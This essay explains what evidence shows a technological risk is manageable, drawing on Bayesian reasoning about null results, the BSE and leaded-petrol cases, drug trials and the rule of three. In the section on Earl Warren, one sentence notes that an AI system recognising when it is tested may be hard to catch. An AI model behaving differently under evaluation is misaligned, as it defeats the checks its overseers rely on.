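# What Counts as Adequate Evidence That a Technological Risk Is Manageable

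## What it means to say that a risk is manageable

The fact that nobody has proved a technology will end in catastrophe does not by itself show that the risk will be managed, because current knowledge about the danger doesn't establish what engineers and governments will do about it. Arguments that make this inference are common. Logicians class them as arguments from ignorance, which take a claim to be false because nobody has proved it true, or true because nobody has proved it false.

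The conclusion may still be right. Many dangerous things are well controlled, and a long search that finds no danger can be a good reason for confidence. But it is hard to say what would repair the argument without knowing what "managed" means, and the word is ambiguous. WRAL TechWire's *Musk announces new AI company* (2023) reported that Bill Gates called the risks of AI "real but manageable" in the title of a blog post. A reader could take the phrase to mean that the worst won't happen even if nobody acts, that somebody knows how to stop it, or that somebody will stop it.

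### Hazard, risk and catastrophe

An invented example helps to distinguish the terms. A dam stands in a narrow valley above a town of 5,000 people. UNDRR's *Hazard*, the United Nations' 2017 definition of that term, lists dam failures among technological hazards.

The risk lexicon published in 2021 by OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as a function of the level of the hazard and the probability that it will cause harm. For a town below a dam, the hazard is the water behind the dam. *Hazard and Risk*, a page from the HSA, Ireland's workplace-safety authority, uses the simpler example of water on the floor of a room, which is a slipping hazard. A barrier that keeps people out reduces the risk to a minimum but leaves the hazard in place. Strengthening the dam would also reduce only the risk, while draining the reservoir would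 remove the hazard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the main reason for preferring to remove a hazard: as long as it exists, an event that nobody anticipated can set it off.

"Risk" also has numerical meanings, and people mix up two of them: the probability of the unwanted event, and the expected harm, which is that probability multiplied by some measure of severity. Suppose that a flood big enough to break the dam comes once in 1,000 years on average and would kill all 5,000 people in the town. The probability is then 1 in 1,000 a year, and the expected harm is 5,000 ÷ 1,000, or five deaths a year. A bad mountain road that kills five people every year has the same expected harm, but highway engineers can study its accidents, and sooner or later they find the bad bend and fix it. The dam's engineers may have no failure to study for centuries, until one kills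 everyone in the town.

A catastrophe differs from ordinary harm roughly in being so large or so irreversible that people cannot treat it as a lesson for the next attempt. Whether a disaster counts as a catastrophe therefore depends on who would need to learn from it. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by whether the victims could recover ("endurable") or not ("terminal"). The failure of the dam would be terminal for the town but endurable for the country, whose engineers would build the next dam differently. After a disaster that was both global and terminal, there might be no engineers left to apply the lesson.

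A risk is manageable if people can keep it within a stated tolerable level by measures that they will actually take in time. Stating the level matters because, as OPSS notes, how tolerable a risk is usually depends partly on how effectively people think somebody is controlling it. If an official assures a town that its dam is under control, the town may tolerate more danger from it, which helps make the assurance true. A level written down beforehand, such as a chance of failure below 1 in 10,000 a year, doesn't change with such assurances.

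### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls the danger from the dam manageable may be claiming any of these:

1. The catastrophe cannot happen.
2. It is improbable, even if nobody does anything about it.
3. Measures exist that would prevent it.
4. People will take those measures in time.

Each claim on the list can be true while the next one down is false. Even an impossible failure may not count as improbable, because people have to act on the probability given what they know. Suppose that the dam rests on sound rock and that no storm could ever fill the valley to the crest, so it cannot fail. But nobody has drilled, and the engineers know only that one dam in ten in the district rests on a hidden layer of weak clay, on which a wall can slide. They are not entitled to call a failure improbable on that evidence, and somebody has to drill to get the geological evidence they lack. Bostrom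 gives a real case of the same kind. Before the first detonation of an atomic bomb, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk at the time, because it had some probability on the knowledge then available.

Now suppose the dam can fail, but only in a flood that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. The chance of such a flood over the next five years is about 0.5 per cent. Suppose also that the gorge is too narrow for a spillway (the channel that carries floodwater past a dam) big enough for that flood, and that nobody knows another way to save the town. The town will probably be fine, but people are relying on the odds rather than managing the risk. The relevant evidence here is flood statistics, and it needs a time span attached, because the chance of such a flood rises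 to about 9.5 per cent over a century, which is harder to call improbable.

A wider gorge might have room for a gated spillway that could easily pass the flood. Whether it would work depends on how much water the channel can carry, how reliable the gates are, and whether a single cause could disable several gates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 probability of failure. Multiplying these probabilities gives a one in a billion chance that all three fail, but only if the failures are independent. A single fire or a repeated maintenance mistake could disable all of them. Similarly, if three spillway gates depend on one power line, losing that line could disable all three.

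A dam's floodgates can be excellently designed and still stay shut in a flood. The operator may have put off repairs through three budgets, or the staff on the dam may have to wait for head office to decide while the water rises. Evidence that the operator will act in time comes from its accounts, its inspection records and what it did the last time safety cost it money, not from hydraulics.

A town below a dam can be safe in more than one way. If a catastrophe cannot happen, nobody needs to manage it, and if it is improbable enough for as long as the dam stands, the town may reasonably decide to accept the risk. Otherwise, the town needs a measure that works and people who will use it. The measure is often easier to demonstrate, because an engineer can show drawings of it, but the drawings are not evidence that people will use it. "The risk will be managed" is a claim about what people will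 do, and the absence of proof that a catastrophe will happen is poor evidence for that claim.

### Proof and evidence

The bare argument also depends on the word "proved". Evidence is anything that makes an answer more or less probable, and there can be a good deal of it without a proof that settles the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a substance that toxicologists test for the first time, with inconclusive results. The tests give scientific grounds for suspecting that the substance harms people, but not enough for a textbook to state it as a fact. Science has good reasons to keep that standard strict for textbooks, but someone who has to decide whether workers should wear masks next week may reasonably act on the suspicion.

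Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should shift a belief. The prior is the probability of a claim before the evidence comes in, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule is simplest with odds in place of probabilities (odds of 1 to 9 are the same thing as a probability of one in ten):

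$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

One dam in ten in the district rests on weak clay, so the prior odds that the dam does are 1 to 9. An inspector then finds a damp patch at the foot of the wall. If 60 per cent of dams on weak clay show such a patch, and 10 per cent of dams on sound rock do, the likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 10 = 6. The posterior odds are then 6 to 9, a probability of 40 per cent. Counting dams gives the same answer. Out of 100 dams, 10 rest on clay and 6 of those are damp, while 90 rest on rock and 9 of those are damp. So 6 of the 15 damp dams, or 40 per cent, rest on clay.

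If an inspection raises the probability that a dam rests on weak clay from 10 per cent to 40, the foundation is still more likely than not to be sound rock, and nobody has proved anything either way. But most people living below the dam would want to know about the increase. "Nobody has proved that the dam is unsafe" is true both before and after the inspection, so someone who knows only that cannot tell whether the probability is 10 per cent or 40.

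If dams on sound rock were damp as often as dams on clay, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the damp patch would be no evidence, however alarming it looked. The result also depends on the prior. An engineer who had reason to start from one dam in a hundred would end up, with the same patch and the same ratio, at a little under 6 per cent. Two competent people can therefore agree about the strength of the evidence but disagree about the danger. The rule also doesn't settle whether the operator or the town must pay for the drilling, which is a question about the burden of proof, or how high the figure has to be before somebody drains the reservoir, which is a question about the standard of proof.

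### Why trial and error runs out

In ordinary engineering, figures like 60 and 10 per cent come from experience. People build things, some of them fail, and later builders learn from the failures what to look for. Learning this way can work well even with poisons. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulated risky technologies, describes how beekeepers noticed damage to their bees soon after farmers took up inorganic pesticides in the 1870s. Entomologists put a net around a tree and its bees, sprayed the tree as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural experts were advising farmers to spray only after the trees had finished blossoming, and orchardists quickly did so.

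The errors in that story were small, and people noticed them soon enough to correct them. Morone and Woodhouse describe how other cases can differ. A trial may expose a whole region or the whole globe. The damage may be irreversible, as when a species dies out. The feedback may also come late. Persuasive evidence of the harm from DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and people kept using it in the meantime.

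With some technologies, even one error of the wrong kind is unacceptable. Wolf Häfele, a supporter of nuclear power, took it as obvious in *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges* (1973) that nobody may learn reactor safety by trial and error. Engineers instead test parts such as the pressure vessel, the pumps and the control rods. But to reason from the parts to the whole plant, they must already have an idea of how the parts will interact, which is one of the things in doubt. They can test larger units, but the results then depend more on the particular circumstances of the test, and a full-scale trial establishes only that one device worked at one time and place. Häfele concluded that engineers can reduce the remaining risk below any chosen level but never to zero, because even if they know the laws of nature well enough, they cannot measure the exact state of every component.

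Bostrom rules out trial and error for the most severe risks, those whose harm would be both global and terminal, because a single failure may leave no chance to learn from it and try again.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky disagrees with this conclusion. In *Searching for Safety*, he argues that taking risks and learning from the errors usually makes people safer than trying to prevent harm in advance, and that avoiding change has high risks of its own. He accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, so the disagreement is mostly about which dangers fall under that exception. Morone and Woodhouse's findings partly support him. They found that trial and error had worked better for pesticides than they had believed possible, although they thought it of limited use for the tens of thousands of other chemicals on the market. Even with the dam, the damp patch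 is an error that people can learn from without much harm. But nobody can wait for the dam to break before deciding whether the town was safe. The evidence has to come beforehand, so nearly all of it is indirect: tests of parts, the history of other dams, calculations, and the habits of the operator.

By the end, a reader who is told that a technology is under control should be able to identify which of the four claims is being made and whether the evidence bears on that claim or a different one. They should also be able to judge roughly how much the evidence should change their confidence in the claim, and what else someone would have to show before they could rely on it.

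## When missing evidence of danger is evidence of safety

John Locke gave the argument from ignorance its Latin name, *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, in 1690, but he used it for a debating trick. Hinton (2018) points out in *On Arguments from Ignorance* that Locke wrote only one sentence about it, describing people who demand that an opponent either accept their proof or produce a better one. Logicians now usually use the name for treating a claim as false because nobody has evidence for it, which Locke's sentence doesn't mention.

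Hinton writes out the modern argument with a premise that people usually leave unspoken. Applied to a technology, it runs:

1. There is no reliable evidence that the technology is dangerous.
2. If it were dangerous, people could reasonably expect to have such evidence.
3. Therefore it is not dangerous.

A lack of evidence of danger supports a conclusion of safety only if we would expect to have found evidence had the danger been real. The argument is then reasonable, though still not a proof, and the two sides can argue about whether that premise is true. If nobody can find any sign of a tiger in a room, there is almost certainly no tiger, because a tiger is hard to miss. Nobody has found aliens either, but the universe is so large that evidence of them might never reach the Earth. Hinton gives the political example of Tony Blair, who accepted in 2004 that Iraq had held no stockpiles of weapons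 ready for use, after 1,200 inspectors had searched for 15 months and found little. Blair had staked a great deal on the weapons being there, and he could draw that conclusion only by assuming that such a large search would have found them.

### Two gaps and a mirror image

The lack of proof that a catastrophe will occur is not enough to show that the risk will be managed. Concluding that the catastrophe is improbable requires Hinton's premise about expected evidence, and concluding from there that the risk will be managed requires another premise about what people will do. For example, sound rock under the dam is no evidence that the operator will repair the floodgates.

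Missing evidence of danger also can't show by itself that a risk is managed, and even proof that no catastrophe will happen wouldn't show this. *On Arguments from Ignorance in Policy-Making* (Andone and Lomelí Hernández, 2022) notes that ruling out one claim supports another only if one of the two must be true. Ruling out rain doesn't show that it is sunny, because it may be cloudy. Similarly, ruling out a dam failure doesn't show that the operator will keep the risk within a tolerable level, because a neglected dam may stand for a century if no large flood comes.

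People who fear a technology can make the same mistake in reverse. Tuzet's *On the Absence of Evidence* (2015) gives two arguments about silicone breast implants. The first concludes that they are safe because there is no scientific proof that they are unsafe. The second concludes that they are unsafe because there is no scientific proof that they are safe. Until someone tests the implants properly, both premises are true, but the conclusions contradict each other. Anyone who rejects "nobody has proved that it is safe, so it will end in disaster" should reject the reassuring version for the same reason.

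The alarming version can seem stronger than it is because it resembles good advice. Hinton discusses an example from the philosopher Douglas Walton: if you don't know that a gun is unloaded, assume that it is loaded. This is a sensible rule for handling guns, but Hinton objects that people who follow it haven't learned that the gun is loaded, only inferred that it might be and acted accordingly. Tuzet similarly distinguishes what is plausibly true from what a court should treat as true. What to assume when nobody knows is a question about the burden of proof, and answering it doesn't change the probability that the implants are harmful.

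### How much a null result should count

Textbooks often illustrate the fallacy of arguing from ignorance with the claim that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) compare this with the claim that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. Both arguments rest on a lack of evidence, but most people would find the drug argument much better. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) concluded that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound, and that other arguments from ignorance can be legitimate.

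By Bayes' rule, a search that finds nothing is evidence of safety to the extent that this result is more likely when the danger is absent than when it is present. The strength of this evidence depends on the probability that the search would reveal the danger if it were there (its detection power) and on how often the search raises false alarms.

Suppose 1,000 new products are waiting for approval and 100 of them are harmful, so the prior probability of harm is 10 per cent. A good test detects 90 per cent of the harmful products and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It passes 10 of the harmful products and 855 of the 900 harmless ones. So 10 of the 865 products that pass are harmful, about 1.2 per cent.

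A poor test has the same rate of false alarms but detects only 10 per cent of the harmful products. It passes 90 harmful products and 855 harmless ones, so about 9.5 per cent of the 945 products that pass are harmful. The manufacturer of a product that passed either test could truthfully say that testing found no evidence of harm. That statement should cut a customer's estimate of the danger to about an eighth of what it was if the test was good, but should hardly change it if the test was poor.

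In general, if *p* is the prior probability of danger, *d* the detection power and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

The prior matters as much here as it did for the damp patch on the dam. Someone who thinks a product is as likely as not to be harmful should put the probability of harm at 9.5 per cent after it passes the good test. Someone who starts from 10 per cent should reach the same figure after it passes the poor test. Two people can therefore agree on the probability that a product is dangerous even though one has seen strong evidence of its safety and the other has seen almost none.

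Repeating a poor test adds evidence of safety slowly. It would take about 42 poor tests in a row, all finding nothing, to match one good test that finds nothing, even if their misses were independent. A test that misses a harmful product because it measures the wrong thing will miss it again when repeated, just as safety valves that share one cause of failure can fail together.

The formula also explains why positive evidence usually seems more convincing than negative evidence. Hahn and colleagues show that if a drug is as likely as not to be toxic, and a test is better than guessing but identifies harmless drugs more reliably than toxic ones, a positive result supports toxicity more strongly than a negative result supports safety. With the good test, a positive result would raise the probability of toxicity from 50 per cent to about 95, while a negative result would raise that of safety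 from 50 to about 90. They add that many clinical and psychological tests are also better at identifying negative cases than positive ones.

All this conflicts with the popular motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Donald Rumsfeld, then the American defence secretary, used it about Iraq's weapons in 2002, and the astronomer Carl Sagan used it about intelligent life on other planets. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) argues that the motto is usually false for anyone who has searched. Tracks in the snow near a cabin are more likely if there is a bear nearby than if there isn't. Finding no tracks is therefore more likely if there is no bear, so it is evidence that there is no bear.

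Stephens's proof has conditions, and when arguments about safety go wrong, they tend to do so by failing one of them. The person must not already be certain of the answer. The thing searched for must be more likely if the hypothesis is true. And the person must take into account everything else they know. If a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying in the cabin, there will be no tracks whether or not a bear has visited, so their absence isn't evidence that no bear came. Their absence also isn't evidence if nobody looks outside. Stephens applies this to medicine: if nobody has looked for a drug's harmful side effects, the lack of evidence for them gives no support at all to the view that there are none. He proves only that a failed search should move belief toward absence. He doesn't say how far, or what someone who has other evidence should believe overall.

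### Whether the search was complete

If a railway timetable does not list a stop at Hatfield, it is nearly certain that the train does not stop there, because the people who compile timetables include every stop. Philosophers say that a body of information like this has epistemic closure, which means that it contains every relevant fact, so a claim that is missing from it is false.

Hahn and colleagues treat closure as a matter of degree. Their example is a colleague named Smith, who "hasn't said that he's not coming" to the staff picnic. If nobody has replied to the invitation yet, this is no reason to expect him. If everybody has replied, Smith must have said that he is coming. In between, the more people have replied, the more confident the organiser can be that Smith is coming. Hahn and Oaksford built this into their formula in 2005 and 2007 by allowing a search to find that the claim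 is true, find that it is false, or find nothing on the subject. How much "nothing" should count depends on how often the search would find nothing if the claim were true, and how often if it were false.

Oaksford and Hahn thought that real records are rarely closed. Hinton disagrees, citing the attendance list his students sign and the team line-ups shown on television before football matches. He would not call an inference from a complete list an argument from ignorance, since the person making it isn't ignorant of anything. He is probably right that such lists are common. But people make attendance lists to record everyone who came, and nobody has a comparable list of the ways a new technology can go wrong. Oaksford and Hahn's view therefore seems more accurate for technological risks.

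When a record isn't closed, Hinton thinks it is important to ask how it is open. A complete list of World Cup winners that doesn't include Poland shows that Poland has never won. If the list has a blank beside one year, we know data are missing, and the inference becomes very weak. In other cases, data may be missing without anyone being able to tell. Some records can never be closed, such as the record of a drug's harmful effects, which would require testing the drug on everyone alive and everyone born later. Regulators instead set a minimum amount of testing, and Hinton concludes that a drug can be safe enough but never perfectly safe.

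Two claims about brain diseases in animals show how much the state of the existing research matters. *The Use of “No Evidence” Statements in Public Health* (Cummings, 2015) contrasts scrapie, a disease of sheep, with BSE, or mad cow disease, which appeared in British cattle in 1986. In 1987 Brown and colleagues finished a 15-year study of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a related human illness, in France, and they also reviewed the world literature. They found no case in which scrapie had passed to a human, and Cummings thinks they were entitled to conclude that scrapie does not pass to humans.

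British officials meanwhile repeated that there was no evidence that BSE could pass to humans. This was true for years, but such diseases can take decades to develop, so people infected in the late 1980s might have shown no symptoms until long afterwards. Officials would have seen no cases in those years whether or not BSE could infect humans. In January 1994 the Chief Medical Officer, Kenneth Calman, was still saying there was "no evidence whatever" that BSE caused CJD, the similar human disease. By October 1995 he was adding that surveillance had to continue for some years because of the long incubation period. In March 1996 Parliament learned that BSE had passed to humans.

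Cummings slightly overstates the case by calling the absence of evidence about scrapie a proof. Fifteen years is a long study, but by Hinton's classification this record could never be complete either. It is more accurate to say that Brown and colleagues' search was likely to find a danger if there was one, while the early search for human BSE had almost no chance of doing so.

### Drug trials, leaded petrol and COVID-19

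A large drug trial provides about the best negative evidence available, but its power to detect a harm depends on how common the harm is. Suppose that 10,000 patients take a new drug and none has a serious reaction. If the drug caused such a reaction in 1 patient in 1,000, the trial would almost certainly have produced at least one case. For a reaction in 1 patient in 10,000, the chance of at least one case is about 63 per cent, and for 1 in 100,000 it is under 10 per cent. The absence of cases is therefore only weak evidence against a reaction as rare as 1 in 100,000. If a million people took a drug with that reaction rate, about ten would have the reaction.

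These figures assume that a doctor who sees the reaction will connect it with the drug. If the drug slightly raises the rate of heart attacks, the extra cases look like any others, so researchers need a comparison group to notice them. If the harm takes ten years to appear, a one-year trial has essentially no chance of detecting it, however many patients take part. A trial that finds no evidence of harm is therefore strong evidence against harms that are common, early and recognisable, but weak evidence against those that are rare, delayed or hard to recognise.

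Much less evidence supported the defence of leaded petrol. LITFL's *Precautionary Principle and the Kehoe Principle*, a page from a medical education site, describes Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist whom the Ethyl Corporation employed in the 1920s. Kehoe defended leaded petrol as safe because there was no convincing published evidence that it harmed people. Doctors still call it the "Kehoe principle" when someone mistakes an absence of evidence of risk for evidence that there is no risk. Later research showed that leaded petrol was harmful, and the United States eventually removed lead from petrol for road vehicles.

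Kehoe's argument was flawed because a lack of published evidence supports safety only if researchers have done studies that would have found the harm, and leaded petrol was then a new product. He wasn't wrong to ask for data, but demanding *convincing* evidence makes the problem worse. A stricter standard for what counts as a finding produces fewer false alarms, but it also makes real harm harder to detect, because weak signs of it are recorded as "nothing found". Someone who sets a very strict standard therefore can't treat a lack of findings as strong evidence of safety.

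Who is silent also matters. In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) gave 95 students a fictional application to study mathematics. In one version, the applicant's maths teacher wrote only that the applicant was punctual and tried to look smart. The students then rated the applicant lower than before, although everything they had read was positive, because a maths teacher would have mentioned mathematical talent if there had been any. The same words had no reliable effect when they came from a tutor who met the applicant once a term. When the maths teacher had already praised the applicant's ability, the remark about punctuality raised the rating.

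In *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) studied sources with something to gain. Their 325 participants read about politicians who ignored a question about whether the government's tax reforms had worked. Participants took the silence as a sign that the reforms had failed, especially when the politician was the finance minister or was asked in a parliament where lying was illegal. A politician who knew the facts and wanted to say the reforms had worked had presumably kept quiet to avoid lying.

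Similarly, a company's silence about harm from its product is some evidence of safety if the company would publish any evidence of harm it found, but no evidence if it would keep quiet either way. If the company publishes a long safety report that leaves out the one test everybody would expect, readers may reasonably lower their opinion of the product, much as the students did with the punctual applicant.

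The difficulty with COVID-19 was that researchers had had little time to study it. Andone and Lomelí Hernández recount that early in the pandemic, researchers had found no evidence that the virus transmitted to children up to age 12. Policy-makers in some countries, such as the Netherlands and Denmark, concluded that children could safely play together and go back to school. Some critics replied that there might be no evidence because there had been little research, or because the research was poor. They could make this point without showing that children were at risk. A few weeks of limited research would probably have found nothing whether or not children caught the virus.

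In August 2020 the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control reported that it had found no significant evidence that schools were driving the spread of the virus. Andone and Lomelí Hernández judge this a reasonable use of the argument, partly because 27 experts from several fields had contributed. Their involvement is a good reason to trust that the report describes the studies correctly, but it is less informative about what the studies could have detected. Some countries, for example, had closed their schools, so studies there could not observe how the virus spread in classrooms during the closures.

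They also require policy-makers to give an overriding reason for acting before the evidence is available. There was one in the pandemic, since doing nothing also carried risks. Reopening schools may have been the right decision, but the justification would have been the harm closure did to children and their parents, together with a rough estimate of the risk, for which "no evidence" was a poor substitute.

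The European Commission stated that there was no evidence that food posed a COVID-19 risk to public health, but it also told shop staff to wear gloves or wash their hands often. Andone and Lomelí Hernández find this awkward, and explain the instruction to staff as a restatement of the general hygiene rules. But the advice makes sense if "no evidence" means a low probability of risk rather than none, because washing one's hands takes so little effort that it is worth doing even when the risk is small.

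### When the absence of evidence looks ominous

On 21 February 1942, at a congressional hearing in San Francisco, a questioner pointed out that Japanese Americans had so far committed no sabotage or espionage. Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, replied that this lack of activity was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He thought the saboteurs were waiting for a coordinated strike, like the one on Pearl Harbor. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* uses this testimony, taken from a book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, to illustrate a rule of probability. If seeing something would raise the probability of a hypothesis, then failing to see it must lower that probability.

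Before anybody knows whether there will be sabotage, the probability that a secret network exists is an average of the probability given sabotage and the probability given none, weighted by how likely each outcome is. An average can't be lower than both of the numbers that go into it, so sabotage and its absence can't both make the network more probable.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a sabotage network exists. If it does, the chance of sabotage by February is 40 per cent, because the network may well be holding back. If it doesn't, the chance is 5 per cent. Sabotage by February would then raise the probability of a network to about 67 per cent, and no sabotage would lower it to about 14 per cent. The more patient the official assumes a network would be, the less the absence of sabotage lowers that probability. But the absence of sabotage would raise it only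 if sabotage were less likely with a network than without one.

Several readers who commented on the essay thought it was unfair to Warren. One suggested that he was weighing three possibilities: no saboteurs, scattered saboteurs acting on their own, and a disciplined organisation. Suppose he gave these probabilities of 5, 65 and 30 per cent, and put the chance of a quiet winter at 100 per cent with no saboteurs, 20 per cent with scattered ones and 90 per cent with an organisation. After the quiet winter, the probability of an organisation would double to 60 per cent, so the calm would be ominous if Warren feared one large attack. But the probability that there were any saboteurs at all would fall from 95 per cent to about 89.

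On the same figures, an act of sabotage would have cut the probability of an organisation to about 5 per cent. This defence therefore implies that sabotage would have made Warren less worried about an organisation, which is hard to believe. Someone who would have been alarmed by sabotage, and is also alarmed by the lack of it, isn't responding to the evidence.

Yudkowsky's principle does not make every clean search result reassuring. A search is less likely to detect a danger that can be hidden, as when the friend covered up the bear tracks, and an AI system that recognises when it is being tested may be hard to catch for the same reason. A clean result then deserves less weight, possibly none. But to treat it as a sign of danger, a critic has to explain why a harmless system would have been less likely to produce it than a dangerous one.

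### How people judge "no evidence"

Psychologists have tested whether people reason this way. In Oaksford and Hahn's 2004 experiment, people read short dialogues and judged how convinced a character should be. Participants found positive arguments more convincing than negative ones, 50 studies more convincing than one, and an argument more convincing when the character already leaned towards its conclusion. These results fit the Bayesian account, although the experiment used only two topics.

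Hahn and colleagues extended this work in 2005 with 73 participants and four new topics, including the privatisation of public transport. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated positive arguments 4.53 on average and negative ones 4.27. The source's reliability mattered far more. Arguments from a reliable source, such as a research body, averaged 5.58, while those from an unreliable one, such as passers-by in a street interview, averaged 3.21. However, these findings only loosely support the account of null results. In the negative version about privatisation, the speaker argued that it was not beneficial, which is closer to a denial than to a search that found nothing.

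In a further, more relevant experiment, 72 students judged inferences from what a library catalogue, a train timetable, hospital notes and newspaper archives did or did not contain. They consistently rated arguments from missing entries below straightforward positive ones. But even the form that textbooks ridicule, in which something exists because no record denies it, scored 3.36 on average rather than zero. How convincing the students found a missing entry depended on the kind of record, and for the library catalogue the same form scored 6.16.

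The largest study, by Cummings, used examples from public health. She gave 879 members of the public aged 18 to 65 a questionnaire with eight short passages, half about real cases and half invented. In each passage, somebody claimed that there was no evidence of something, usually a danger. Cummings varied whether the body of knowledge was complete and whether anybody had searched it thoroughly. In one passage, several thousand people in North America, the UK and Europe had taken part in trials of a new asthma drug, and an independent committee had considered all the evidence and found none that the drug was unsafe. Participants answered "yes", "no" or "don't know" when asked whether the drug was safe, and explained their answer. Two simple comprehension questions disguised the purpose of the exercise.

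| Body of knowledge | Search | Accepted the conclusion, main results | Accepted it, real cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Thorough | 68.4% | 71.4% (scrapie) |
| Complete | Limited | 33% | 17.6% (genetically modified food) |
| Incomplete | Thorough | 16.6% | 25.3% (swine flu vaccine) |
| Incomplete | Limited | 10.3% | 20% (BSE) |

Cummings concludes that the public is reasonably good at judging these arguments. The gap between the top row and the others supports her conclusion, as do many of the explanations people gave. A 50-year-old man pointed out that asbestosis can appear 30 years after exposure, and asked how anyone in the late 1980s could have known the incubation period of a human form of BSE. The order of the lower rows is less certain. The 33 per cent comes from a single invented passage about a food additive. Among the real cases, more people accepted the claim about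 BSE than the one about genetically modified food, even though the search was limited in both cases and the body of knowledge about BSE was also incomplete. People's prior beliefs about the two subjects may have influenced their answers.

She was struck by how sharply acceptance fell when only one of the two conditions failed, and she suggests that people have trouble with double negatives such as "not unsafe". There may be a simpler explanation. A search finds a danger only if the body of knowledge contains a sign of it and the searcher comes across that sign, so detection power is roughly the product of the two probabilities. If both are 90 per cent, detection power is 81 per cent. If one drops to 20 per cent, detection power falls to 18 per cent, and raising the other can't bring it above 20. People were therefore roughly right to give a scientist little credit for the extensive literature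 on an additive when he hadn't read much of it.

Participants may have been too trusting in the case of the asthma drug. About two thirds accepted the reassuring conclusion when the evidence was of this quality, and one man wrote that after several thousand tests the drug "must be safe for human use". But several thousand patients are too few to reveal a reaction that affects 1 person in 100,000. Some of those who refused to call the drug safe may have had this in mind.

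## What a record without failures shows

The arithmetic of drug trials can also be used in reverse, to calculate how high the failure rate might still be after a given number of trials without a failure. Defenders of a technology often cite such a record, counted in flights, miles or years without an accident. A long record is evidence of safety, but people usually infer more safety from it than it supports.

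### The rule of three

Suppose a surgeon has done 100 keyhole operations and has never cut a bile duct by mistake. Let *p* be the probability of cutting it in any one operation, and assume *p* stays the same and the operations are independent. The chance of *n* clean operations in a row is $(1-p)^n$. If *p* were 1 per cent, the chance of 100 clean operations would be 37 per cent, so a surgeon with that rate could easily have this record. If *p* were 10 per cent, the chance would be about 1 in 38,000.

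Statisticians usually draw the line at 5 per cent. They look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance, and call it the 95 per cent upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 100 clean operations, the surgeon's rate of cutting bile ducts could still be as high as 3 per cent. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded their fellow surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), during the boom in keyhole surgery, when some were claiming series of operations with no deaths, or even no complications. They recommend the rule for series of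 more than 30 operations. For 10 operations, it gives 30 per cent, while the exact bound is 26 per cent.

The bound means that a surgeon whose rate was 3 per cent would have a record this good about one time in 20. It doesn't mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that this surgeon's rate is below 3 per cent. Imagine 200 surgeons who each do 100 operations, with a 3 per cent chance of cutting the bile duct in each operation. About ten of them will have a clean record by luck. If only those ten publish their results, readers will conclude that the operation is much safer than it is.

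The rule can also overstate risk. Suppose an operation has three steps, each of which could injure the patient, and 100 patients have come through all three unharmed. The rule gives an upper bound of 3 per cent for each step, and adding these gives about 9 per cent for the whole operation. Applying the rule directly to the whole operation gives 3 per cent from the same patients. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule because its pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds, and because comparisons between treatments can become incoherent when people use the rule for some treatments and other methods for the rest.

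*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends putting existing knowledge into the prior and reporting the whole posterior distribution, rather than a deliberately cautious bound that can backfire when somebody uses it in a later calculation. Surgeons usually know something about a new operation before the first patient, such as how often bile ducts were cut in the older version. The advice is sensible for surgery, where the older operations are similar and many have been performed. For a technology without close relatives, somebody has to justify the prior, and the risk estimate may depend almost entirely on it.

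### Testing a reactor's protection software

Engineers face the same problem with systems that act only when something else goes wrong, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Each occasion when such a system has to act is called a demand. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a system that survives 4,602 test demands without failing, which allows its engineers to claim with 99 per cent confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000.

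The calculation is the same as for the surgeon, but with a stricter threshold. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands would have only a 1 per cent chance of handling about 4,600 demands without a failure, so that many clean demands would support a claim of one failure in 1,000 at 99 per cent confidence. (The exact number is 4,603, or 4,602 if we start by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely.) At 95 per cent confidence, about 3,000 would be enough. Claiming a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many demands, so a claim of one failure in 10,000 would need about 46,000 clean demands at 99 per cent confidence.

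Bishop and colleagues list two assumptions behind the figure. The oracle, which is engineers' term for whoever or whatever judges the test results, must never mistake a failure for a success. Each kind of demand must also occur in the tests as often as it would in service. In practice nobody is certain of either assumption, and the 99 per cent does not account for that doubt.

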